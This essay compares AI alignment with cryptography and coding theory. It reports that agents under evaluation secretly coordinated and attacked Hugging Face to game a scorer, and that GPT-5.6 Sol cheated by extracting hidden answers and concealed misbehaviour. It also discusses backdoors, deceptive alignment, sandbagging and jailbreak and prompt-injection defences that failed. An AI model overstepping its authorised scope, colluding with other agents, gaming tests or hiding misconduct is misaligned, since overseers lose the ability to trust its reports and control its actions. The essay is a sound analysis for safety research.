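MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security, argues that this kind of search matters more than whether there is an adversary. Its example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. Only one input in 10^2,300 is bad, so random inputs arriving at a billion per second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program and looks for a bad input might find one, so a failure rate measured on random inputs does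 not predict what a search will find.

Much of the threat model is easy to fill in for this kind of opposition. Its goal is a high score, and its limit is the computing the developer pays for. But the threat model lacks a definition of a break. A break would be a high score earned in a way the developer doesn't want, and a developer who could define that precisely could have built the definition into the score.

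Cryptographers who use more computation on a longer key make the attacker's job harder, but a developer who uses more computation on training may also make a flaw easier to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million of the strategies a system might try gets the top score by cheating. A developer who samples a thousand strategies at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting one, and with ten million samples it is almost certain. Real training can find one faster than random sampling because it builds on whatever has scored well so far. A better scoring method would make cheating rarer, but the developer is the one running the search and usually has to extend it to get a more capable system.

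### An opponent more capable than its designer

If the adversary is the trained model itself, developers can decide what it has access to, at least initially. They don't know what its goals are, and finding out is a large part of the alignment problem. They also don't know exactly what it can do, and its capabilities may change with the next training run.

Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with security fails when the opponent is far more capable than its designers. Adapting a remark of Schneier's, he distinguishes between security that keeps a little brother out of your files, security that keeps out major governments, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He thinks the third kind is unobtainable, and that people would have trouble knowing they had it even if they did. Against a government, a defender can make reading files over the internet harder than sending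 someone to break into the house. If the difference in ability is more like that between a mouse and a human, the opponent may find a route that no designer considered, perhaps through the people involved, since human brains have no security guarantees.

This argument is stronger for whole systems than for ciphers. An AI with a billion times the computing power of the key-guessing machine above would still need about 10,000 years to try every 128-bit key. Intelligence wouldn't speed up the guessing, but it might help the AI find a shortcut that human cryptanalysts have missed. It would also help the AI attack everything outside the game. So the cipher might survive a superhuman opponent when the organisation using it would not. Alignment researchers don't know of any gap between the effort of attacking and the effort of defending that would protect the rest of the system.

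Developers could try to make the opponent's ability irrelevant. MIRI's dialogue gives the example of an AI that might improve itself overnight. Its developers could try to predict how fast it will improve, or they could have it stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more. The second design doesn't require predicting the speed, but it does require the measurement and the stopping mechanism to work, which is a lot to assume if the AI has a reason to interfere with them.

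Yudkowsky says that if an AI would hurt people were it all-knowing and all-powerful, its designers have built the wrong AI. He calls this the Omni Test. Designers who use it don't need to estimate the opponent's limits, but they have to specify goals that are safe even for an AI without limits.

Researchers could also define several opponents of increasing ability, as security engineers do with casual hackers, criminal gangs and states. They could then use a method that works on the next few generations of AI without claiming that it would work on a superintelligence. Somebody would still have to judge how capable a new model was, and a capable model might have reasons to appear weaker than it is.

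### Whether training thinks back

Quintin Pope objects to treating the training of an AI's values as a security problem. In computer security, attackers adapt. If a defence blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will switch to the other 1%, and soon the defence will block almost nothing. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, doesn't adapt like this. If a technique gives an AI good values 99% of the time, it will keep doing so, because training has no attacker looking for the cases where it fails. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

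Pope accepts that malicious users are adversaries, but not that the model is one. When he made this argument in 2023, clever users could get chatbots to break their rules, but the chatbots didn't steer ordinary conversations towards breaking them. He also thinks perfect resistance is the wrong standard, because enough pain or exhaustion could make anyone behave badly, and we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. He would instead judge a person or an AI by whether they try to avoid such situations. He grants that a sufficiently bad failure would produce a hostile AI, but that AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it.

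He is right that gradient descent isn't plotting against anyone, and his critics largely agreed. They replied that training still searches possible programs for one that scores well, so researchers have to ask which program it will find. Whether that program is hostile may depend on the scoring and the training data. MIRI had made much the same point six years earlier in its dialogue, with the example of the one-kilobyte program.

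The 99% figure also becomes less reassuring over many training runs. If each run has a 1% chance of producing an AI with bad values, there is an even chance that at least one of 69 independent runs will do so, and the developers may not know which. Pope suggests catching the failures by comparing models from different runs, which would work well if the runs failed in different ways. But runs that share a flawed score and the same data may fail together. Somebody in the same dialogue proposes a password scheme with a similar weakness, in which seven keys are hidden in different places. An intruder who has found the first two keys has probably discovered some general way in, so the other five add little.

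Another reply is that an AI with a lasting goal has a reason to get around any rule that blocks it, even if nobody trained it to be hostile. Chatbots had few opportunities to do this, but AI agents have more, and a group of agents provided a test of this claim in 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally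 given many of them impossible tasks, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but still took part.

The account is limited because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

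The incident counts against part of Pope's argument, since no malicious user told the agents to attack anyone. It doesn't show that gradient descent was working against its designers. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, but METR didn't examine that claim. Pope had also allowed that a failure in training could produce an adversary, and that exception no longer looks remote.

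The replies to Pope do better. Agents under pressure to score well searched for ways around the rules, and some of what they found was dangerous. But a high score may not have been all they wanted. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, notes in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, which is odd for a system that only wants to maximise its own score. The agents also already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks, and were worried that the scorer would reject them for having cheated. Cotra had assumed beforehand that they wanted to steal the answers.

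Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. So people can disagree about the agents' goals even after investigators have reviewed more than a thousand transcripts, many of which include the agents' reasoning.

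A theorist might not need to settle this. The guessing game for ciphers doesn't depend on why the attacker wants the message, because even the smallest success counts as a break. An alignment researcher could similarly count any action outside an agent's authorised scope as a break, whatever the motive. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would be harder to apply to an agent with a broad assignment, such as running a company's computer systems, because somebody would have to define the agent's scope in advance.

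The evaluation also relied on keeping the agents separate. Together, they reached some milestones that METR thinks they could not have reached alone. Isolation limits agents only until one of them finds a way to reach the others. A cryptographer's limit on computing, by contrast, already allows for cooperation, because a million machines that divide up the keys are no better than one machine a million times as fast.

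## Whether there is a fixed object to prove things about

In a cryptographic security game, both sides know exactly what is being attacked. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), for example, specifies every step of the cipher. With a 128-bit key, AES scrambles each 16-byte block of data in ten rounds. The rounds replace bytes according to a fixed table, move and mix them, and combine them with material from the key. A phone and a bank's server that apply the same key to the same block get the same 16 bytes. A faulty implementation can leak the key, but the cipher hasn't changed since the US government's standards agency published it in 2001.

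Nobody has proved that AES is secure. When cryptographers prove things about larger systems, they assume that it is. The best published attack on the version with 128-bit keys is only about four times faster than trying every key. An attack that failed in 2005 is still evidence of security in 2026 because people are still using the same cipher. The fixed design therefore matters at least as much for the evidence as for the proofs.

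Codes are fixed too. A compact disc from 1982 still plays because today's players use the same error-correcting code. But a theorem can also cover an object nobody has written down, as Shannon's did when he averaged over random codes. He could calculate the average because he chose the random procedure and kept it simple. Training a neural network is also partly random, but nobody can calculate how the average network it produces will behave in unfamiliar situations.

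Developers also keep changing a network after training it. They fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) and connect it to tools such as email or a web browser. Suppose a toy network takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and outputs 4a + 5b. The output can't exceed 9, which proves that it stays below a safety limit of 10. If fine-tuning then raises the 5 to a 7, the output can reach 11. The old proof is still correct for the original network, but it doesn't apply to the one in use. If the next version multiplies its inputs instead of adding them, even the method of proof may no longer work.

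Changes in training methods can also affect safety work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1, a model that writes out long passages of reasoning before it answers. The training mainly rewarded correct final answers. As other developers released similar models, safety researchers gained a new source of evidence in the models' written reasoning, which METR's investigators read after the Hugging Face attack. But a safety method that depends on reading this reasoning won't work on a later model that reasons in internal numbers instead of text.

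Theorists can get around the problem in three ways. They can prove things that hold for any network, prove things about agents in general, or check a network's outputs without analyzing the network itself.

### Theorems that hold for any network

Certified robustness offers a good example of a theorem that doesn't depend on the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around an ordinary image classifier.

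1. It makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
2. It runs the original classifier on every noisy copy.
3. It returns the most common label.

Call the probability of the most common label p_A and the probability of the runner-up p_B. The new classifier's answer can't change as long as the total change to the picture is smaller than

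R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its middle. Suppose that σ is 0.5, that the original classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and that the other 1% are all "dog". Then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 − (−2.33)) ≈ 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits these figures. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and his co-authors show that the "cat" vote falls fastest if the original classifier divides cats from dogs along a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, "cat" still has about 63% of the vote after a shift of length 1, and it keeps its majority until the shift reaches 1.16.

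Since the proof allows for the worst classifier, it needs no assumptions about the real one. The theorem will still apply if a developer fine-tunes or replaces the network, but p_A and p_B will change, so someone has to measure them again for each picture.

A radius of 1.16 is also quite small. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker could alter a thousand values by about 9 steps each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who changed them all equally could move each by less than one step. Attacks on image classifiers are usually allowed 8 steps on every value, which permits changes of length 12 in a picture of this size.

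Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With σ at 0.5, the new classifier labelled 57% of the pictures correctly, but only 37% were both labelled correctly and certified to a radius of at least 1. Certifying one picture meant labelling 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds. Each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

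They also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the original classifier. For any change to the input longer than R, there is an original classifier that fits the same figures but for which the prediction changes. So anyone who wants a stronger guarantee has to assume something about the network and check that the assumption still holds after the next round of training.

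Researchers have since extended the method to other shapes of noise, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes a line of negative results. Certificates for networks that control machines are at an early stage. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann writes that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She favours training a second network to act as a certificate. It would assign a number, something like an energy level, to every state of the grid, and if that number always falls, the grid will settle. Finding such a certificate is hard, but checking one is much easier.

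Very little of alignment is about keeping an answer constant. A robustness certificate for the label "cat" doesn't show that the picture is of a cat, and a model with bad goals could pursue them robustly. With language models, there is also no original input from which to measure a radius.

### When a defender can detect a hidden trigger

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) prove results closer to the worry about bad goals. They ask when a defender can tell that a program is about to depart from its normal behaviour. They start from a game, as cryptographers do, and prove theorems about whole classes of programs.

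1. An attacker chooses a program from the class, along with the range of inputs it will normally receive.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the program so that it answers differently on the trigger, while changing its answers on at most a tiny share of normal inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original program with a normal input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to say which.

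One defence is to learn what the program normally does. The defender runs it on some normal inputs, uses the outputs to predict what it should output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Rarer changes are easier to catch because the defender's samples are less likely to include an altered output.

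If computing time is unlimited, the defender's success depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its programs can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. The defender's chance of failing is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times the share of altered answers. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered answer in a million, the product is 0.001, so the defender will nearly always be right. But a network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. With a VC dimension of a billion and the same share of altered answers, the product is 1,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

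A defender with realistic computing limits can still succeed whenever the class is easy enough to learn. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can reliably beat guessing when the class is all programs of moderate size.

Some narrower classes can be defended with much less computation. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and the defender only has to count the questions. Suppose the tree has 1,000 possible endpoints. A random input has at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given endpoint 20 or more questions deep, so fewer than one random input in a thousand will get that far. The tree needs a long series of questions to treat one rare input differently, so a very long path is a warning sign. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if, like this one, it is based on how the program reaches its answer.

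Their interest in triggers comes from an analogy with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when they are missing. They point out that the analogy is flawed. The attacker's method in the game has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, but training doesn't have to produce bad behaviour on a random input, which makes the real problem harder. The defender in the game also doesn't see how the attacker built the program, while a developer has the training data and a record of the whole process, which may make the real problem easier.

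They also find learning-based defences unsatisfying for alignment, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for mechanistic defences but know of few examples.

These theorems show that mathematicians can prove useful things without a fixed object if they can describe a narrow enough class. Trained networks probably vary much less than programs in general, but nobody has described the narrower class they belong to. Christiano and his co-authors leave open whether defence is possible even for circuits with very few layers.

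### Theorems about agents in general

Kosoy studies what all intelligent agents have in common. If a future AI plans towards goals, a theorem about planning should apply to it whatever its architecture. But the theorem has to establish how well the agent will do in the real world, which leads to a difficulty that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls nonrealizability.

An ideal learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. The usual guarantee is that it will eventually do nearly as well as if it had known the truth from the start, assuming the truth is on the list. A real agent can only use hypotheses it has enough computing power to evaluate, and a full description of the world, which includes the agent itself, is far too complicated to be one of them.

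For example, suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time. The true figure is 55%. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, the evidence favours 30% over 80% by about 35 billion to one. The agent is now practically certain of something false, and more data will make it more confident. If offered even odds, it will bet on tails every time and lose 55% of its bets.

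Researchers have a rich theory of how to handle this in prediction. Kosoy writes that they understand it much less well for agents whose actions affect what happens next, which are the ones that matter for alignment. The problem is harder still with several agents. If Alice's model of the world includes a simulation of Bob, and his includes a simulation of Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. A mathematical construction avoids this loop, but only if all the agents use the same version of it, as though somebody had coordinated their designs.

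Kosoy's own remedy, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. The agent with the coin could believe that heads comes up between 40% and 70% of the time, and choose the bet that does best in the worst case. A hypothesis like this can be true even though the agent knows little else about the coin. However, the resulting agent is more cautious and has weaker guarantees.

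A theory of agents would also have to connect to a particular trained network. Kosoy lists this as a separate problem, because researchers need to know which systems are agents, and with what goals, without assuming the answer. Trivial answers are easy to get, because any behaviour is ideal for an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. By that standard, a thermostat and a chess program both count as agents. She thinks a better theory can rule out such descriptions. Until it does, a theorem about agents may be true and lasting without anyone knowing whether it applies to a particular network.

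### Checking the output and leaving the network alone

Guaranteed Safe AI is meant to avoid both difficulties by moving the fixed object outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model that predicts what an output would do, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the output meets the specification according to the model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

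One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would relate DNA sequences to the diseases they could cause, and the specification would set a maximum risk. Whatever kind of AI had designed a sequence, the machine would make it only if the verifier had established that its risk was below that maximum.

This is the most direct answer to the problem of changing networks. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the effort to go into writing good specifications and developing methods of verification. Developers could then reuse both for each new AI system, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing each time. The world model may also be simpler than the network, in the way that the rules of chess fit on a page but a full description of what a strong chess program does would be too long for anyone to write.

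The guarantee is only as good as the world model. The paper calculates that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps, but only about 37% for 1,000.

Critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about starting conditions. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that checking DNA this way would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't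 know what much of human RNA does.

Dickson also interpreted the approach as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that a specification can allow for a small probability of harm. The correction is fair, but that probability still has to come from a world model that someone has reason to trust.

Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI's model could be stored in its weights in a form no one can read, and the proposal needs a model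 that people can check.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper says a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and understandable, and suggests proving that an output is safe for a whole set of things people might do, which resembles Kosoy's remedy for the coin. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce such a set for human psychology. A set that is too narrow will leave out things people really do, but one wide enough to be safe will include disastrous reactions to harmless advice, and the verifier may then have to reject almost everything. Another commenter on the same post called it "risible" to claim that useful bounds of this kind were feasible, although someone else thought the proposals for securing software could be saved.

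The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved in that direction with its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to use advanced AI under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. It hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

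ARIA had set aside £18 million to fine-tune specialised models for modelling and proving. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the abilities he needed anyway. He would probably have selected none of the teams that applied. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and spent the money on an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write proofs.

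The political side of the plan also changed. Ammann, the new director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page states that fast progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA will finish its first round of projects on physical systems but has dropped the second. It is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on Android phones and systems for containing AI agents.

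ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for changing the plan, so the change isn't evidence that the original mathematics was impossible. But the programme will now do less to test whether anyone can build trustworthy models of the messy systems that critics worry about.

Software is also much easier to prove things about, because engineers can write it down as completely as a cipher. An earlier American programme showed that verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Hatfield-Dodds supports work like this but says it is no substitute for making AI safe. Ammann wants to use AI agents for the proofs without trusting them blindly, since a small, fixed program can check each proof. She acknowledges that how much the agents can contribute will still depend on how aligned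 and reliable they are, and she lists as an open question whether today's alignment methods will keep working through large advances or changes of paradigm.

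## Whether success and failure can be recognised

Coding theorists can tell when they have succeeded, but cryptographers can mostly tell only when they have failed. The difference matters because alignment researchers may be able to recognise only success or only failure.

### What coding theorists can measure

An engineer can find a code's error rate by sending known data and counting the mistakes, and can also measure how far the code's performance is from Shannon's limit.

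By 2001 that distance was tiny. *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (Chung, Forney and colleagues, 2001) studied a channel that adds random noise to the signal for each bit instead of flipping some bits. A stronger signal can overcome such noise, so engineers express a code's distance from Shannon's limit as the extra power it needs, measured in decibels. Every 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. The paper's best code, which sends two bits for every bit of the message, came within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, which is about 0.1% more power than the theoretical minimum.

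The figure is a calculated threshold for infinitely long blocks. Above that signal strength, errors can be made as rare as one likes by lengthening the blocks. In simulations with blocks of ten million bits, a somewhat simpler code came within 0.04 decibels of the Shannon limit, or about 0.9% extra power, with one wrong bit in a million. An engineer who needs shorter blocks to reduce delay has to accept a larger gap.

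Very rare errors also take a long time to measure. To be 95% confident that a disk drive makes at most one error per 10^15 bits, the target in MacKay's example, someone has to read about 3 × 10^15 bits without a mistake, assuming errors are independent. That takes five weeks at a billion bits per second, but it is feasible. Measuring the noise doesn't change it, and the result will hold for as long as the noise stays the same.

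### What cryptographers can demonstrate

Nobody can measure a cipher's security like this, because security concerns every efficient attack, including those nobody has tried. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes claims about a defence as implicitly universal, since the defence should withstand all attacks, whereas an attacker only has to show that one attack exists. No number of failed attacks can therefore prove that a defence is secure, though a single successful attack would refute the claim.

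An attack can settle the matter, though. Suppose a toy random-number generator multiplies its last output by a secret number a, adds a secret number c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. If its first three outputs are 7, 38 and 92, an attacker knows that, up to multiples of 101,

38 = 7a + c and 92 = 38a + c.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 54 = 31a (mod 101), which has only one solution, a = 5, so c = 3. The attacker can now announce the next two outputs, 59 and 96, before the generator produces them. Anyone can check the prediction, so the inventor cannot dispute that the generator is broken.

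Dai gives an example in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025). While Dai was an intern in the cryptography research department of a large software company, someone in another department invented a generator and planned to use it in a product, rejecting the standard advice to use an established algorithm. Dai had no experience with this type of cryptanalysis but quickly found an attack that convinced the inventor to give up. Dai says such experiences are so common that cryptographers learn early to distrust confidence in their own designs.

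### Ideas that are hard to break

Dai thinks alignment researchers badly need the same lesson and have no comparable way of learning it. Their work depends partly on philosophy, including metaethics, which asks what values are and whether anyone can be wrong about them. Philosophical ideas are rarely open to what Dai calls "clean attacks". A critic can usually show only that an idea has a consequence most people find hard to believe, and a determined supporter can simply accept it, which the inventor of a predictable generator can't do. Philosophers also have no equivalent of the well-tested algorithms that Dai's employer could fall back on.

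One commenter on *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* asked what carries over from cryptography, where the advice against homemade designs makes sense because people can use designs that have survived years of attack. No metaethical theory has a comparable record. Dai replied that the common feature is overconfidence, which philosophers show when so many of them firmly hold positions that can't all be true. The commenter is right that the advice is much less useful without a safe alternative. But the objection doesn't refute Dai's point about feedback, and the lack of an alternative arguably makes the situation look worse.

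One commenter denied that disagreement should make people less confident. When two sides have conflicting intuitions, one can ask where each intuition came from and discount any that people would have even if it were false. For example, the commenter suspected that people believe in objective right and wrong because societies reward strong moral convictions. This is a reasonable way to choose between philosophical positions, but people can also dispute where an intuition came from, and the commenter admitted that this explanation wasn't fully satisfying.

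Two others worried about the effects of the advice. One predicted that people would go along with whoever was around them, and the other pointed out that cryptography would get no new algorithms if its researchers took the warning literally. Dai had tried to prevent this reading by writing in a footnote that researchers should keep inventing ideas but shouldn't build highly consequential systems that depend on them without extensive review and a consensus that they are likely to be right. The footnote answers the second worry better than the first, since a consensus can form because nobody wants to object.

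One commenter thought Dai was too generous to philosophy. As a student, the commenter had noticed that an argument against the existence of abstract ideas seemed to refute itself when applied to the idea of an abstract idea. The professor shrugged and neither agreed nor explained what was wrong with the objection. Whether or not the student was right, the anecdote suggests that a clean attack requires a flaw that someone can demonstrate and an audience that feels obliged to respond.

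Theory-first alignment includes claims of both kinds. Hay's objection to AIXI was a clean attack, and theorists can check one another's proofs, increasingly with software. But no proof checker can establish that a theorem uses the right definition of an agent, or that it describes the systems people will build. Someone who defends a bad definition can accept its odd consequences, as Dai's philosophers do. Formalising an idea therefore makes only some of its failures easy to recognise.

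### Defences that failed a second test

Research on altered images is much closer to cryptography, because everyone agrees on what counts as a break. The results show that researchers can recognise failure well and still badly misjudge success.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences that had passed peer review at one of three leading machine learning conferences. Each defence illustrated a different idea. The team chose them before knowing whether the attacks would work and reported on all thirteen. In 2017 almost no researchers tested their defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counted only three of the thirteen papers without such a test.

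Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences. Most did not improve robustness even partially, although the team allowed that some of the underlying ideas might work in another form. They contacted the inventors of every defence before submitting the paper. One group never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

So both requirements for a clean attack were met, and failure was as easy to recognise as in Dai's story. Yet most of these inventors had already looked for failure and concluded that there was none. Carlini gives three reasons. Testing a defence properly is difficult, and there aren't enough qualified reviewers for the fifty to a hundred defences submitted to each conference. Inventors also have little incentive to test hard, because someone who breaks their own defence after six months of work has nothing to publish.

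Defences have failed repeatedly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists earlier rounds in which researchers evaded ten methods for detecting altered images, and then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference. In the slides for a talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasts this record with that of ciphers that use a shared secret key. Cryptographers arrived at AES, which he calls "basically perfect", in less than six years, whereas after more than six years machine learning researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. Carlini did see progress in evaluation, where people had become very good at knowing how to test a defence if they tried hard enough.

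Failure is defined clearly enough here that a program can score it. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), an AI agent working by itself broke 18 of the 24 defences that resembled homework exercises, but only 9 of the 51 that used researchers' original code. Newer agents may do much better, and automatic attacks that cost little to run would help inventors find flaws in their defences before publishing.

In the closest successor to the 2020 study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences that are meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and from prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. They had four kinds of attack, three automated and one relying on people, and for each defence they picked the attack that seemed most likely to succeed. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power and recruited more than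 500 participants for a public competition.

The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Against the new attacks, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. For two defences that modify the model's instructions, failure rates rose from as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks to more than 95%. For a defence that relies on extra training, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. One of the more resistant filters still failed 71% of the time. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so these figures can't be used to rank them, but the gap between the old and new results is far too large to be explained by the differences in testing.

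People were better at this than programs. On a selected group of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can't prove a defence robust. At best, they show that a tester tried as hard as possible to break it and failed. Cryptanalysts are in the same position, but can also rely on reductions and on the enormous amount of computation needed to guess a key. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if someone could beat it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

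A few defences have done better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, in which an automated attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets and changed its approach after each failure. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

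If those attacks were a random sample of future ones, the tester could be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for the disk drives, that fewer than one in 5,000 would succeed. But they aren't a random sample of what an attacker with a new idea would try. The filter's narrow task is a better reason for optimism about it. A program can compare a response with a list of known secrets, but nobody can give it a list of everything harmful.

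Testers can at least decide beforehand what would count as failure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing newer defences, which control what an AI agent may do, against an attacker who knows the rules. If almost no strong attacks succeed, these defences are better than the older ones, but if they fail as the older ones did, their published scores weren't measuring security. Stating this in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

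### Three scores for one model

In all these tests, people agreed on what counted as a successful attack. With more capable systems, evaluators sometimes can't agree on how to score what they have seen.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

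| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Scores can differ widely depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts five long tasks, solves one honestly, fails one and cheats on three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator excludes the tasks where the model cheated, the rate is 50%, but only two tasks remain. METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or more.

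Each rule is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend. This was a test of ability, which should be easier to measure than goals.

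The result can also depend on the text a defence receives. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports an experiment on a guardrail, a component meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the measured benefit was statistically significant in either three of four comparisons or none, depending only on which text the experimenters put into one internal slot. A stronger attack wouldn't have exposed this problem, so the lesson that researchers took from Tramèr and colleagues isn't enough to guarantee a sound measurement.

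### When fewer failures could be bad news

METR recognised that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, and found it partly reassuring that this failure could be recognised. The model also concealed misbehaviour, but fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring of the model's use inside the company had uncovered relevant incidents. METR took this as evidence that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

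In coding theory, if the error rate falls and the channel hasn't changed, the code has improved. A falling failure rate in alignment could mean either that training has fixed the problem or that the tests no longer find it.

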